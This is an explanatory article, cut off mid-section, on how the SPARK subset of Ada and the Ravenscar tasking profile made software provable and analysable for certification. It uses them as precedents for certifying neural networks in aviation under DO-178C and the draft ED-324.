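# SPARK and the Ravenscar Profile as Precedents for Certifying Machine-Learning Systems

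## What certification asks of software and why learned functions are hard to certify

SPARK and the Ravenscar profile are restricted forms of Ada, a programming language that the US Department of Defense commissioned in the 1970s for embedded systems such as flight computers. SPARK leaves out parts of the language so that a tool can prove, before a program runs, that the program will not divide by zero, overflow a number or read past the end of an array. The Ravenscar profile leaves out most of Ada's features for running several tasks at once, so that engineers can calculate whether each task will finish by its deadline.

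Machine learning has no settled equivalent of SPARK or Ravenscar. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data, and nobody can tell what it will do by reading its parameters. Whether a restriction could do for such models what SPARK and Ravenscar did for ordinary software depends on what the restriction has to achieve. Aviation has the most explicit rules on this.

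### Certification and assurance levels

A product is certified when an authority accepts evidence that it meets the rules. For civil aircraft, the main authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A company seeking approval proposes how it will show compliance, does the work and submits the results. For software, it usually follows DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the American body RTCA and, as ED-12C, by its European counterpart EUROCAE. The standard describes objectives, activities for meeting them, and the evidence that would show they have been met.

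Companies do not have to use DO-178C. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the standard as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. The European version, EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), requires any alternative to ensure an equivalent level of software safety. A company may therefore propose a neural network, provided it can find comparably strong evidence and persuade the authority to accept it.

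Much of the evidence concerns how people built the software because, as the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains, engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but a complex one has too many states to test or even list. For complex systems, the company may instead rely on development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

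How much of this work a company must do depends on what a failure could cause. A safety assessment classifies each failure by severity, and the severity sets the design assurance level (DAL) of the software involved. The table takes the severity for each level from *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing software for certification, and the definitions and probability targets from the FAA.

| Level | Worst failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
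|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, routine extra work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
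| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement |

The probabilities apply to the failure of a whole function, including its hardware. Hardware wears out, but a programming error is present from the start and takes effect whenever an input triggers it. Engineers therefore seldom try to compute a failure rate for the code and instead work to the rigour required for its level.

### From requirement to code

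Under DO-178C, developers write high-level requirements for the software based on what the aircraft system needs. They refine these into a design consisting of an architecture and low-level requirements. They then write source code from the design and compile that code into the executable that runs on the aircraft. The standard defines low-level requirements as those "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information" (quoted in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018).

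In an invented example, the high-level requirement is to warn the crew when usable fuel falls below a reserve. A low-level requirement might be that a certain function adds three tank readings in kilograms and returns "true" if the sum is below the reserve. A programmer can write that function without further information. Traceability means that a reviewer can start from the line that adds the readings and identify the requirement it serves, or start from the requirement and find the line.

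Developers then test the program against both layers of requirements, using normal and abnormal inputs. They also measure structural coverage, which at its simplest is the share of program statements that the tests execute. If no test executes a statement, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the program may contain code that nobody requested.

Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, reported that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. They also reported that nobody had attributed a death to faulty implementation of software requirements since the previous edition of the standard came out in 1992. This is a strong record, but it covers only code that departs from its requirements, and the article notes that errors in fielded systems tend to be in the requirements themselves.

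### Proof in place of tests

A specification states what a component must do, independently of how it is implemented. Verification means showing that the component does it. A test checks one input at a time, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every input the specification allows. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, lets companies replace some tests with proofs. It covers deductive methods, such as theorem proving; model checking, which searches all the states a system can reach; and abstract interpretation, which runs the program on whole ranges of values at once. *DO-333 Case Studies*, a NASA report by Cofer and Miller, applies each of the three to the same example, a dual-channel flight guidance system.

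Airbus had begun earlier with a technique called unit proof, which Moy and Ledinot describe. It replaced some of the testing of critical software on the A400M, A380 and A350. During design, an engineer writes each low-level requirement as a contract, with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. For the fuel function, the precondition could be that each reading lies between zero and the tank's capacity, and the postcondition that the result is "true" exactly when the sum is below the reserve. Someone then writes the function in C, and a theorem prover tries to show that the code meets the contract for every permitted input. Airbus still tested the high-level requirements, which its engineers had written informally, and checked that the compiler preserved the properties proved of the source code. Even with that extra work, unit proof took less effort than unit testing,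 mostly because engineers could easily rerun the proofs after a change.

Dassault-Aviation used proof experimentally on the flight control software of its Falcon jets, in units of about 50,000 lines, to check that abnormal inputs could not break the program's internal assumptions. Abstract interpretation proved about 85 percent of these assumptions, and deductive tools proved the rest. The setup took an expert about a month, and the company then saved roughly a person-month on each software release.

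Structural coverage does not apply to a proof, since there are no test runs to measure. DO-333 replaces it with other activities. In one that bears directly on machine learning, developers must show that their requirements specify an output for every input condition. This takes a minute in the fuel example. Moy and Ledinot add that formal methods cannot solve the more general problem of finding every missing requirement.

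### Why a smaller language helps

No tool can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever divide by zero. If one could, it could also tell whether a program with no divisions finishes, because adding a last line that divides by zero makes a new program that divides by zero exactly when the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell whether a program finishes for all programs. Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of what a program computes, except trivial ones that all programs have or all lack. Such questions are called undecidable. Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a tool could go through every state, but most programs have too many states to check.

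A tool that always returns an answer must therefore have at least one of three limitations. It may miss some errors, which makes it unsound, since a sound analysis never declares a program safe if it can fail. It may be sound but raise false alarms about correct programs. Or it may accept only programs written in a smaller language, without the features that defeat the analysis.

Avionics developers cannot take the first option, because DO-178C does not allow unsound tools. Moy and Ledinot give the example of code that serves no requirement. Developers have to look for such code, but any automatic tool precise enough to be useful would miss some of it, so DO-333 leaves the search to human reviewers. The second option is limited in practice, because engineers who must dismiss thousands of false alarms will stop reading them. Moy and Ledinot found that abstract interpretation usually produced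 too many, though it succeeded with Astrée, a tool built for one restricted class of software.

Restriction seldom makes the whole problem decidable. It removes the hardest cases, and programmers supply contracts to help the tool with the remainder.

### What a neural network is

A neural network is a sequence of simple arithmetic steps in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products together with one more number, the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

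ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A unit with weights 2 and −1 and bias −3 gives 4 for the inputs 4 and 1, since 8 − 1 − 3 = 4. For the inputs 1 and 2 the sum is −3, so the unit gives 0. With x for the list of inputs, W₁ and W₂ for tables of weights and b₁ and b₂ for lists of biases, a small network computes

y = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Larger networks repeat the pattern, with up to billions of weights. The ReLU lets the network's output change slope at many points, so the network can approximate very complicated functions. Without it, the layers would be equivalent to a single linear formula.

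Developers choose a network's layers, and training sets its weights. In supervised training, they start from examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs of runway signs with their text. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual cycle. Developers split the examples into three sets. An optimiser passes the first set through the network in batches, measures the error with a formula called the loss, works out how much each weight contributed to it, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error. The second set shows whether the network is merely memorising, and the third gives the final score. Engineers may then shrink the network to fit the aircraft's computer by deleting connections or storing the weights with fewer digits. After that they freeze the network, and any later change reopens the whole qualification. The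 learned function is the frozen network's input-output behaviour, and inference is running that network on a new input.

As a program, a network of this kind is already very restricted. It has no pointers or loops of unpredictable length, and it performs the same number of steps on every input. An algorithm can always decide whether its output stays within given bounds over a given range of inputs, although the computation required can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. The undecidability that led to restrictions on ordinary languages is therefore not what makes networks hard to certify.

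### The missing link

In 2019 EUROCAE and the engineering body SAE International set up a joint committee on AI in aviation. Its first publication was a 61-page statement of concerns, which SAE International published as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021) and EUROCAE published in Europe as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (ER-022, 2021). This gap analysis compares existing standards with the way people develop machine learning and records where the two do not fit.

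The committee restated the central gap in slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In conventional engineering, people design software for other people to read, and they can trace the source code to functional requirements. In machine learning, the training process produces the low-level design, and nobody can trace that design directly to its intended function. For example, nobody can say which requirement a particular weight in a sign-reading network serves, because training adjusted all the weights together to reduce one overall error. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, points out that individual lines of source code trace to specific requirements no better than weights do. Most of those lines just multiply and add, and they would be much the same in a network that estimated fuel.

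Structural coverage also cannot expose unintended behaviour in a neural network, because any test satisfies it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage.

One way around the gap is to treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a case study aimed at level C, does this. The approach is defensible because a programmer can implement a frozen network without further information. But the link from the network to the high-level requirement that it read signs correctly then depends on testing the network on sample images. Relying on those tests matters less at level D, where, according to Cofer, even ordinary software is almost a black box, and testers check it against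 its requirements with very little attention to its internal structure. At higher levels, it leaves a serious gap in the evidence.

The high-level requirement can itself be hard to write. In the talk *EUROCAE WG114*, joint committee members Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021) observed that people very often apply machine learning to tasks that are difficult to specify, such as detecting pedestrians. The committee has been drafting the standard ED-324/ARP6983 to address these gaps, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed it as under development.

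Engineers can restrict machine learning in several ways. They can restrict how they train and use a model, for instance by forbidding learning after deployment and keeping the model away from functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft. They can restrict the file that records the trained model and the code that runs it, so that they can show that the program on board computes the same function as the network they tested. This approach is the most similar to SPARK, and it applies to the part of the chain below the missing link. They can also restrict the architecture, meaning the kinds of layers and their arrangement, which might make some properties of the learned function itself provable. Finally, they can limit the network to proposing actions and have a simpler component, which they can verify in the ordinary way, decide whether the aircraft carries them out.

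## SPARK: restricting Ada so that programs can be proved

SPARK grew out of work on Pascal. In the mid-1980s, a group at the University of Southampton built SPADE, a set of program analysis tools, and had modest success verifying programs written in a subset of Pascal. Bernard Carré and Trevor Jennings then defined a subset of Ada 83, the first standard version of Ada, and called it the SPADE Ada Kernel, or SPARK.

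SPARK's designers wanted a language rich enough for real embedded systems, and they wanted proofs that would hold for any compiler and processor. Chapman, Dross and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, call the second aim particularly challenging. Ada leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, and in some error cases it does not define what the program will do. A proof that relied on one compiler's choices could be wrong for another. The designers therefore removed the features that made a program's meaning depend on the compiler, or added an analysis to confirm that the program did not rely on them.

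Other features of Ada made proof easier. A programmer can declare a type for fuel in kilograms that runs from 0 to 20,000, and an analysis can then rule out overflows that would be possible if the variable could hold any number. Ada also separates the declaration of a subprogram (a procedure or function) from its code, which gives programmers a natural place to put a contract.

Program Validation Limited, which came out of the Southampton work, developed SPARK until the company became part of Praxis Critical Systems in 1994. In the early 1990s, the Eurofighter Typhoon programme chose SPARK for all its systems in the highest risk class. Provers and computers were still weak, so at first the programme used only the restricted language and an analysis of which variables could influence which others.

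Contracts in early SPARK were specially marked comments, which Ada compilers ignored. Ada 2012 made contracts part of Ada, and SPARK's developers responded by redesigning SPARK from scratch. The new version, SPARK 2014, uses Ada's contracts, which a program can also check as it runs, so engineers can test and debug them like other code.

### What SPARK restricts and why

Two names are aliases if they refer to the same piece of memory. Suppose a procedure sets A to 1 and then sets B to 2. If A and B are different variables, A is still 1 at the end, but if the caller passed the same variable for both, A is now 2. An analysis that allowed for this would have to determine, at every assignment, which other variables might have changed. SPARK instead forbids any call that would let a procedure change a variable under one name while using it under another. The rule is still in force in the current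 user's guide from AdaCore, the company that now develops the SPARK tools. The guide's chapter *Language Restrictions* explains that proofs about programs with aliasing are less precise and take more manual work.

A function has a side effect if calling it does something besides return a value, such as change a variable elsewhere. In the expression F(1) + G(1), F might change a variable that G reads, and the sum would then depend on which function ran first. Functions also appear in contracts, where a prover has to treat them as mathematical functions that always give the same result for the same inputs. For these reasons, SPARK did not allow functions with side effects for many years. According to AdaCore's *SPARK 25 Release Notes*, a programmer can now mark a function as having side effects, but may call it only directly on the right-hand side of an assignment, where nothing else in the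 expression can interfere. This makes it easier to use C libraries, which contain many such functions.

Pointers are a harder case of aliasing. A pointer holds a memory address, and copying it creates a second route to the same memory, which an analysis cannot find by comparing variable names. SPARK had no pointers until 2019, when its developers adopted the idea of ownership from the programming language Rust. Ownership means that only one pointer at a time may be used to change a piece of memory. After the assignment Y := X, the memory belongs to Y, and the SPARK tool rejects any later attempt to read or change it through X. The prover can then treat a pointer as a box that is either empty or holds a value, and the formulas look much like those for programs without pointers. Programmers can build simple lists and trees this way, but not a doubly linked list, in which both neighbours of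 an element point to it.

Exceptions complicate proof because they give a program extra ways to leave a subprogram. When something goes wrong, an exception passes control to a handler, perhaps several calls away. An ordinary postcondition describes the state only after a normal return, not the state in which the handler starts. SPARK in the 1990s had no exceptions. Later versions allowed a raise statement only if the tool could prove that it would never run. According to AdaCore's *SPARK 24 Release Notes*, a procedure may now raise exceptions if its contract lists them, and the programmer can attach a separate postcondition to each.

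The next table compares the current rules with those that *The Value of Verification* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 1999) gave for a project begun in 1993.

| Ada feature | In SPARK in the 1990s? | In SPARK in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Aliasing | No | Only where it cannot cause interference |
| Functions with side effects | No | Only with a special mark, and only in simple assignments |
| Pointers | No | Yes, under ownership rules |
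| Exceptions | No | Yes, if contracts declare them |
| Recursion | No | Yes, with proof that it ends |
| Generics (code templates) | No | Yes, with separate analysis of each use |
| Goto | No | Forward jumps only |
| Concurrent tasks | No | Only under the Ravenscar profile or its extension, Jorvik |

SPARK still forbids backward jumps because they can create loops that the tool would not recognise. Ordinary functions must also finish on every permitted input. A function that runs forever never returns a result, so it trivially meets any postcondition, even an impossible one such as the result being greater than itself. If a caller's proof assumed that postcondition, anything could be proved from it.

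The subset has grown quickly in recent years. *The Work of Proof in SPARK* (Dross, 2022) gave side effects in functions and exception handling as examples of features the tool did not support, and the next few releases added both. AdaCore's *SPARK 26 Release Notes* add support for variables that might hold values outside their declared type, such as raw data from a sensor. In most of these cases, the developers replaced a ban with a narrower rule that a tool could check, and programmers had to write extra contracts to use the feature. A language can therefore start out very restricted and add features back as people find ways to analyse them.

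Programmers can mark some parts of a program as SPARK and write the rest in full Ada. The tool enforces its rules only on the marked parts.

### Proving that X + 1 does not overflow

One of the programs in AdaCore's *Basic Examples* adds one to a number:

```
procedure Increment (X : in out Integer) is
begin
   X := X + 1;
end Increment;
```

The words "in out" mean that the procedure both reads and changes X. An Integer here is 32 bits, so its largest value, Integer'Last, is 2,147,483,647. Ada requires a check that the result of the addition fits. Normally this check happens while the program runs, and a failure raises an exception. GNATprove, the SPARK analysis tool, tries to prove beforehand that the check cannot fail.

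To do this, it turns the check into a verification condition, which is a logical formula whose truth means that the check always succeeds. The important part of the formula is the upper limit:

For every integer x, if −2,147,483,648 ≤ x ≤ 2,147,483,647, then x + 1 ≤ 2,147,483,647.

This is false, because x might already be 2,147,483,647. GNATprove warns that the addition might overflow, gives that value as a counterexample and suggests a precondition. The programmer can add one to the declaration:

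```
Pre => X < Integer'Last
```

The precondition gives the formula another assumption:

For every integer x, if −2,147,483,648 ≤ x ≤ 2,147,483,647 and x < 2,147,483,647, then x + 1 ≤ 2,147,483,647.

This is true because a whole number below 2,147,483,647 is at most 2,147,483,646. The proof now succeeds, but each call needs a proof that the precondition holds.

Suppose another procedure sets X to 0 and calls Increment twice. The first call is fine because 0 is below the limit. The second call fails the analysis, although anyone can see that X is 1 by then. GNATprove examines one subprogram at a time and uses only the contracts of the subprograms it calls, without looking at their code. Increment has no postcondition yet, so as far as the proof goes X could be anything after the first call, including Integer'Last. Dross tries the postcondition that X is greater than before, and this is still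 too weak, because Integer'Last is greater than 0. An exact postcondition solves the problem:

```
Post => X = X'Old + 1
```

X'Old means the value of X before the call. The prover can now work out that X is 1 when the second call begins.

This method takes more work, because the programmer has to write contracts, but it scales to large programs because GNATprove can analyse them in small pieces. GNATprove can also check a subprogram before anyone has written the code it calls.

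Each proof uses several programs. GNATprove first checks that the code follows the SPARK rules, then runs a flow analysis, which traces how data moves through the program. This rules out uninitialised variables and aliasing, so later steps can assume there are none. GNATprove then translates the program into WhyML, the language of Why3, a verification platform developed by the French research institute Inria. Dross gives the translation of Increment, which assumes that x is in the range of an Integer, checks that evaluating the precondition cannot itself cause an error, assumes the precondition and then goes on to the body. GNATprove also produces a second version for callers, with a contract but no body.

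Why3 generates the verification conditions and passes them to three automatic provers, Alt-Ergo, cvc5 and Z3. These are SMT solvers, which combine logical search with built-in rules for arithmetic, arrays and other common data types. They run one after another until one proves the condition. GNATprove varies the translation to suit each prover. For example, it can represent the same machine number as a mathematical integer for Alt-Ergo and as a sequence of bits for the other two, because some proofs are easier in one form than the other.

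The analysis is sound, but it cannot prove every correct program. When a proof fails, the code may be wrong, a contract may be too weak, or the provers may have run out of time. The programmer can help the provers by adding intermediate steps to the code as assertions. Loops usually need a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. For a loop that sets the entries of a table to zero one by one, the invariant might be that all the entries visited so far are zero. GNATprove proves this for the first pass, and then proves that if it holds on one pass it also holds on the next.

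### Five levels of proof

AdaCore's *Applying SPARK in Practice* divides the use of SPARK into five levels, each of which includes the guarantees of the levels before it.

| Level | What the analysis establishes | Source of the property | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code keeps to the SPARK subset | SPARK's rules | A step on the way to higher levels |
| Bronze | No reads of uninitialised variables and no harmful aliasing | SPARK's rules | As much of the code as possible |
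| Silver | Absence of runtime errors | Checks that Ada requires | The default for critical software |
| Gold | Particular safety or security properties | Contracts for those properties | Code on which those properties depend |
| Platinum | The code meets all its functional requirements | Contracts for all the requirements | Only the most critical parts |

Silver needs no functional specification from the user, because the definition of Ada supplies the checks. GNATprove finds every division, array access or other operation that needs one. Programmers still have to write some contracts, but these can be as simple as the precondition of Increment, which follows from the size of an Integer and doesn't describe the procedure's purpose. According to AdaCore, the provers typically handle 95 to 98 percent of runtime checks automatically. Engineers prove the rest manually or review and justify them.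 After covering every check, they can compile the program without runtime checks, which usually slow a program by around 10 percent.

Another of AdaCore's examples shows the limits of Silver. A procedure that should swap X and Y contains the two lines X := Y and Y := X. The first line overwrites X, so both variables end up with the old value of Y. No runtime error can occur. GNATprove warns that the program never uses the initial value of X, but it cannot detect that the result is wrong, because nothing in the code specifies that the procedure should swap the values. If the programmer adds a postcondition that each variable must end with the other's old value, the proof fails and GNATprove gives a counterexample.

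For a neural network that reads runway signs, a Silver-level proof could establish that the code running the network never reads past the end of the table of weights. It would provide no evidence that the network reads the signs correctly. A Gold or Platinum proof would need a contract that defined a correct reading.

AdaCore calls Platinum "seldom applicable" because of the effort it takes. Much of that effort goes into ghost code, which is used only for specification and proof and can be discarded by the compiler. Chapman and colleagues report that for a library of red-black trees, a data structure for fast searching, the contracts were twice as long as the program and the ghost code was five times as long. Proofs of this kind can also be fragile. If only one of the provers can prove a formula, a small change to the program or to GNATprove may make that prover fail, and someone then has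 to repair the proof.

*Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder* (Dross, Foliard and colleagues, 2019) describes how Altran, the company that took over Praxis, matched these levels to the criticality of the software. Silver was the default at every design assurance level, though engineers sometimes settled for Bronze at level E. From level D upwards, they considered adding Gold for properties that were easy to prove and hard to test, such as a lift never moving with its doors open. They used Platinum only for software at around levels A and B, and at B they could more easily argue that testing was enough.

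### Results in industry

The most detailed early evidence comes from SHOLIS, a system that warns crews on naval ships when conditions are unsafe for helicopters to take off or land. Praxis wrote the software for the UK Ministry of Defence under a standard that required formal methods. The team specified the system in Z, a mathematical notation, proved properties of the specification, and then wrote the code in SPARK. They proved that the safety-critical code met its specification. They also proved that none of the SPARK code could cause a runtime error, since a crash anywhere could have stopped the critical parts too.

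The code had about 14,000 lines of executable statements and 20,000 lines of contracts and other proof annotations. King and colleagues report about 9,000 verification conditions, of which 5,900 concerned runtime errors and 3,100 functional and safety properties. The automatic tool of the time proved 6,800 of them, and engineers proved nearly all the rest with an interactive tool. King and colleagues also recorded how many of the project's 19 person-years went into each phase and which faults each phase found.

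| Phase | Share of faults found | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Z specification | 16% | 2.5% |
| Unit testing | 16% | 25% |
| Proof of the code | 5.5% | 4% |
| System validation testing | 21.5% | 9.5% |

Code proof found about twice as many faults per unit of effort as unit testing did, even though much of the unit testing came first and had already removed the easier ones. But this count gives clerical slips and dangerous errors equal weight. Most of the faults found by code proof were runtime errors that could occur only in unlikely circumstances, while unit testing found several that could have appeared in normal use. One exception was a sequence of button presses that put the system into an invalid state, which the team discovered through a failed proof and a developer then reproduced on the test installation. Proof of the specification was by far the most efficient phase,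 perhaps partly because it was the first to look for faults. Three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which also sold the SPARK tools.

Lockheed used SPARK in the mission computers of its C-130J transport aircraft and in their backup units, about 200,000 lines of source code in all. After the aircraft was certified, another company, AeroSystems International, analysed all the aircraft's software for the British government's purchase. Praxis Critical Systems' brochure *SPARK* summarises the results. The analysts found significant safety-critical errors in code that had already been certified at level A. SPARK code had a tenth as many remaining errors as code in ordinary Ada, which had a tenth as many as code in C. Lockheed had not used SPARK's proof tools on the SPARK code, so the improvement came from the restricted language, the simpler analyses and the way the company worked.

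These ratios come from the seller of the tools. The languages were also used in different systems on the aircraft, so differences between the teams and their tasks may explain part of the gap. The analysts found no statistically significant difference between level A and level B code, which suggests that the extra work for level A had not removed many more errors.

SPARK has since worked on a much larger scale. Chapman and colleagues describe iFACTS, a set of tools that helps British air traffic controllers predict aircraft paths and detect conflicts. It has more than 200,000 lines of SPARK, and proving the absence of runtime errors involved over 120,000 verification conditions. Controllers at the Swanwick centre have used it since 2011.

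These projects had experienced teams. In 2016, the French defence company Thales tested how engineers who knew Ada but not formal methods would fare with SPARK 2014 on four pieces of air defence software. Dross and colleagues report failures as well as successes.

In one trial, engineers had five days to bring a program of around 300,000 lines up to Bronze level. They did not finish, mainly because the program was so large and they had to rewrite its pointers, which SPARK did not yet support. In another, an experienced programmer worked on a numerical procedure of fewer than ten lines. Setting up a test environment took less than an hour, but writing contracts took about ten times as long, and the contract ended up as long as the code. The first postcondition, that a time value would increase, was false because adding a very small number to a very large one in floating-point arithmetic can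 leave the large one unchanged. The corrected version, that the value would not decrease, still could not be proved from the precondition. Thales decided not to pursue Gold for numerical code in the near future. Neural networks consist almost entirely of numerical code, so the method may be hard to apply to them.

The other two trials went better. One concerned a program that generates Ada code for packing and unpacking data. Two days of work produced a proof about buffer overflows in the generated code and removed a hidden weakness that had remained through up to fifteen years of use. In the last trial, engineers brought the 7,000 lines that controlled the main states of a 70,000-line system to Silver in less than a day. They added contracts for the safety properties in less than another day, and the automatic provers then completed the proofs without much difficulty.

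In 2017, Thales moved part of a cryptographic library from C to Ada and then to SPARK, and reached Gold for its key security requirements. GNATprove could automatically prove 90 percent of the code in a second library once that code had suitable contracts. AdaCore supported the trials and helped write the report on them. Overall, new users could easily reach Silver on code that used few pointers, and Gold was practical where the property was simple to state.

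The chip company NVIDIA adopted SPARK more recently, starting with a trial in 2018. Its vice-president of software security, Daniel Rohrer, told AdaCore that NVIDIA wanted to favour provability over testing. In June 2025 the two companies published the resulting development process for anyone to use. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the process explains that it covers some of the company's safety-critical vehicle software, up to ASIL D, the most demanding level of the car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, and applies only to software units written entirely in Ada. The document describes a process and does not measure results, so it is evidence that a large company finds SPARK practical, but not that its software has fewer faults.

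### What SPARK leaves unproved

A SPARK proof shows that code satisfies its contracts, but not that the contracts are correct. On SHOLIS, many of the faults found in system validation testing were in the requirements or in the team's translation of them into Z, and in these cases the code correctly implemented a mistaken specification.

The proof also applies to the source code and assumes that the compiler translates it correctly. The SHOLIS team found a bug in their compiler's optimiser and switched the optimiser off. They also found that the compiler sometimes produced code that reserved memory while the program was running, which SPARK's rules aim to prevent, and one engineer had to write a script to search the compiled code for this. AdaCore's current tools do not prove that a program will never run out of memory.

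At the edges of a program, SPARK code interacts with hardware and with software in other languages. The drivers for the SHOLIS displays and sensors had no formal specification, so the team often named the unknown function that a driver computed and listed the inputs it depended on. This made the proofs' assumptions explicit, but someone still had to check them by other means. Engineers can now check some of these assumptions by running the contracts as tests. On some British military projects, Capgemini Engineering (formerly Altran) proved the absence of runtime errors in all the code and then checked the contracts during integration testing, which allowed it to drop unit testing.

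The proof also does not cover how long a program takes to run. The SHOLIS team used a separate tool to find the maximum number of statements each subprogram could execute, and combined this with a measured speed to get a rough upper limit on running time. The application ran as a single process on one processor, so the estimate did not have to account for competing tasks.

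## The Ravenscar profile: restricting concurrency so that timing can be analysed

A flight computer usually does several jobs at different rates. It might adjust the control surfaces every 4 milliseconds, update the aircraft's position every 6 and redraw a display every 12. In systems that needed certification, programmers traditionally put all these jobs into one process, as the SHOLIS team did. They often used a cyclic executive, a fixed timetable that calls one procedure after another and then starts again. *Guide for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile* (Burns, Dobbing and Vardanega, 2017) explains that such a program is easy to analyse but hard to change. Programmers may have to cut a long job into artificial pieces to fit the timetable, and the timetable has no natural place for events that arrive unpredictably.

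Ada lets a programmer divide a program into tasks and write each one as though it had the processor to itself. A scheduler in the run-time library, the supporting code that the compiler adds to a program, chooses which task runs at each moment. Under priority-based pre-emptive scheduling, it always runs the highest-priority task that is ready, interrupting a lower-priority one if necessary. Each task can then keep its own period, but it becomes harder to tell whether every task will finish on time.

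### How tasks get in each other's way

Suppose the navigation task has locked the position data and needs the sensor log, while the display task has locked the sensor log and needs the position data. The two tasks are deadlocked, each waiting forever for the other to release its lock.

Priority inversion is harder to spot. Suppose the display task, which has the lowest priority, locks the position data. The control task, which has the highest priority, needs the same data and has to wait. This wait should be short, but the medium-priority navigation task may interrupt the display task. The control task then has to wait for the navigation task too, even if the two share no data. With more medium-priority tasks, the wait has no fixed limit.

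In full Ada, tasks can also create and abort other tasks, change priorities, and call one another directly. An analysis would have to allow for every order in which these actions could occur. AdaCore's *Concurrency (CON)*, a chapter of guidance on high-integrity software, describes analysing the full set of tasking features as intractable, both technically and in cost. The early high-integrity subsets of Ada therefore left out tasks altogether.

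### From a workshop to the Ada standard

Researchers had meanwhile worked out how to calculate whether tasks with fixed priorities would meet their deadlines, as long as the tasks interacted only in limited ways. In April 1997, the eighth International Real-Time Ada Workshop met in the Yorkshire village of Ravenscar and defined a set of tasking features that allowed this analysis. The definition has changed little since, though the ninth workshop, in March 1999, added suspension objects, which are flags that one task can set and another can wait for.

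The Ravenscar profile was implemented before it became part of the Ada standard. Burns's *The Ravenscar Profile*, a short definition that followed the tenth workshop in September 2000, mentions at least two full implementations. After that workshop, the participants asked the body that maintains the standard to adopt the profile. They agreed on a formal definition in 2002, and Ravenscar became standard in Ada 2005, according to *Pragma Profile* in the manual for GCC, a widely used compiler. The current official guidance, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for the use of the Ada Ravenscar Profile* (2025), replaced a 2005 edition and adds support for processors with several cores.

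The workshop started with an analysis that already worked and removed the features the analysis could not handle. Anyone designing a similar profile for machine learning would first need a working analysis.

### The main restrictions

Ravenscar tasks interact mainly through protected objects. A protected object combines shared data with the operations that tasks may perform on it, and lets only one task at a time change the data. Some of these operations are entries. A task that calls an entry may have to wait until a condition, called the entry's barrier, is true. For a store of sensor readings, the entry might be "take the next reading" and the barrier "the store is not empty".

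| Restriction | What it rules out | What engineers can then determine |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks exist from start-up and never end | Creating or aborting tasks while the program runs | The full list of tasks that compete for the processor, and the memory they need |
| No direct calls between tasks | The rendezvous, in which one task calls another and waits for it to respond | Where tasks can make each other wait |
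| One entry per protected object, with at most one task waiting | Queues, and choices between waiting tasks | Which task goes ahead when a barrier opens |
| Simple barriers | Any barrier more complex than a single true-or-false value | How long it takes to check a barrier |
| Fixed priorities | Changing a task's own priority while the program runs | Which tasks can interrupt which others |
| Ceiling locking | Deadlock over protected objects, and priority inversion without a limit | The longest time a lower-priority task can hold up a higher-priority one |
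| Delays only until a stated time | Delays for a length of time | When each periodic task becomes ready |

The rule about delays prevents a small timing error. A task might calculate that it should sleep for 3 milliseconds, but another task could take over the processor before the sleep begins, and the first task would then wake up late. If the task instead sleeps until a particular time, the interruption doesn't change when it is due to wake.

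The profile forbids tasks from ending because a task could otherwise stop without anyone noticing. A task that has nothing more to do waits indefinitely.

Ceiling locking solves both problems with locks. Each protected object has a ceiling, which is a priority at least as high as that of any task that uses the object. A task runs at the ceiling priority while it uses the object. If the control and display tasks share the position data, the ceiling is the control task's priority. The display task runs at that priority while it uses the data, so the navigation task cannot interrupt it. The control task may have to wait for the display task to finish with the data, but it does not also have to wait for the navigation task.

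A deadlock requires two tasks that each hold an object the other needs. This cannot happen on a single processor. While the display task is inside an object that the navigation task also uses, it runs at a priority at least as high as the navigation task's, so the navigation task cannot run and take a second object until the display task has left the first. The profile also forbids tasks from suspending themselves inside a protected object, because that would let the other task run.

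The same reasoning makes ordinary locks unnecessary on a single processor. In *Mission-Critical On-Board Software Using the Ada 95 Ravenscar Profile*, Ruiz explains that when a running task reaches a protected object, no other task can be inside it, because that task would be running instead. The run-time library therefore only has to raise the task's priority when it enters the object and lower it when it leaves.

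### Calculating response times

A task's response time is the time from the moment it becomes due until it finishes. Response-time analysis calculates the longest possible response time for each task and compares it with the task's deadline. The equation is:

Rᵢ = Cᵢ + Bᵢ + Σⱼ ⌈Rᵢ / Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

The symbols have these meanings:

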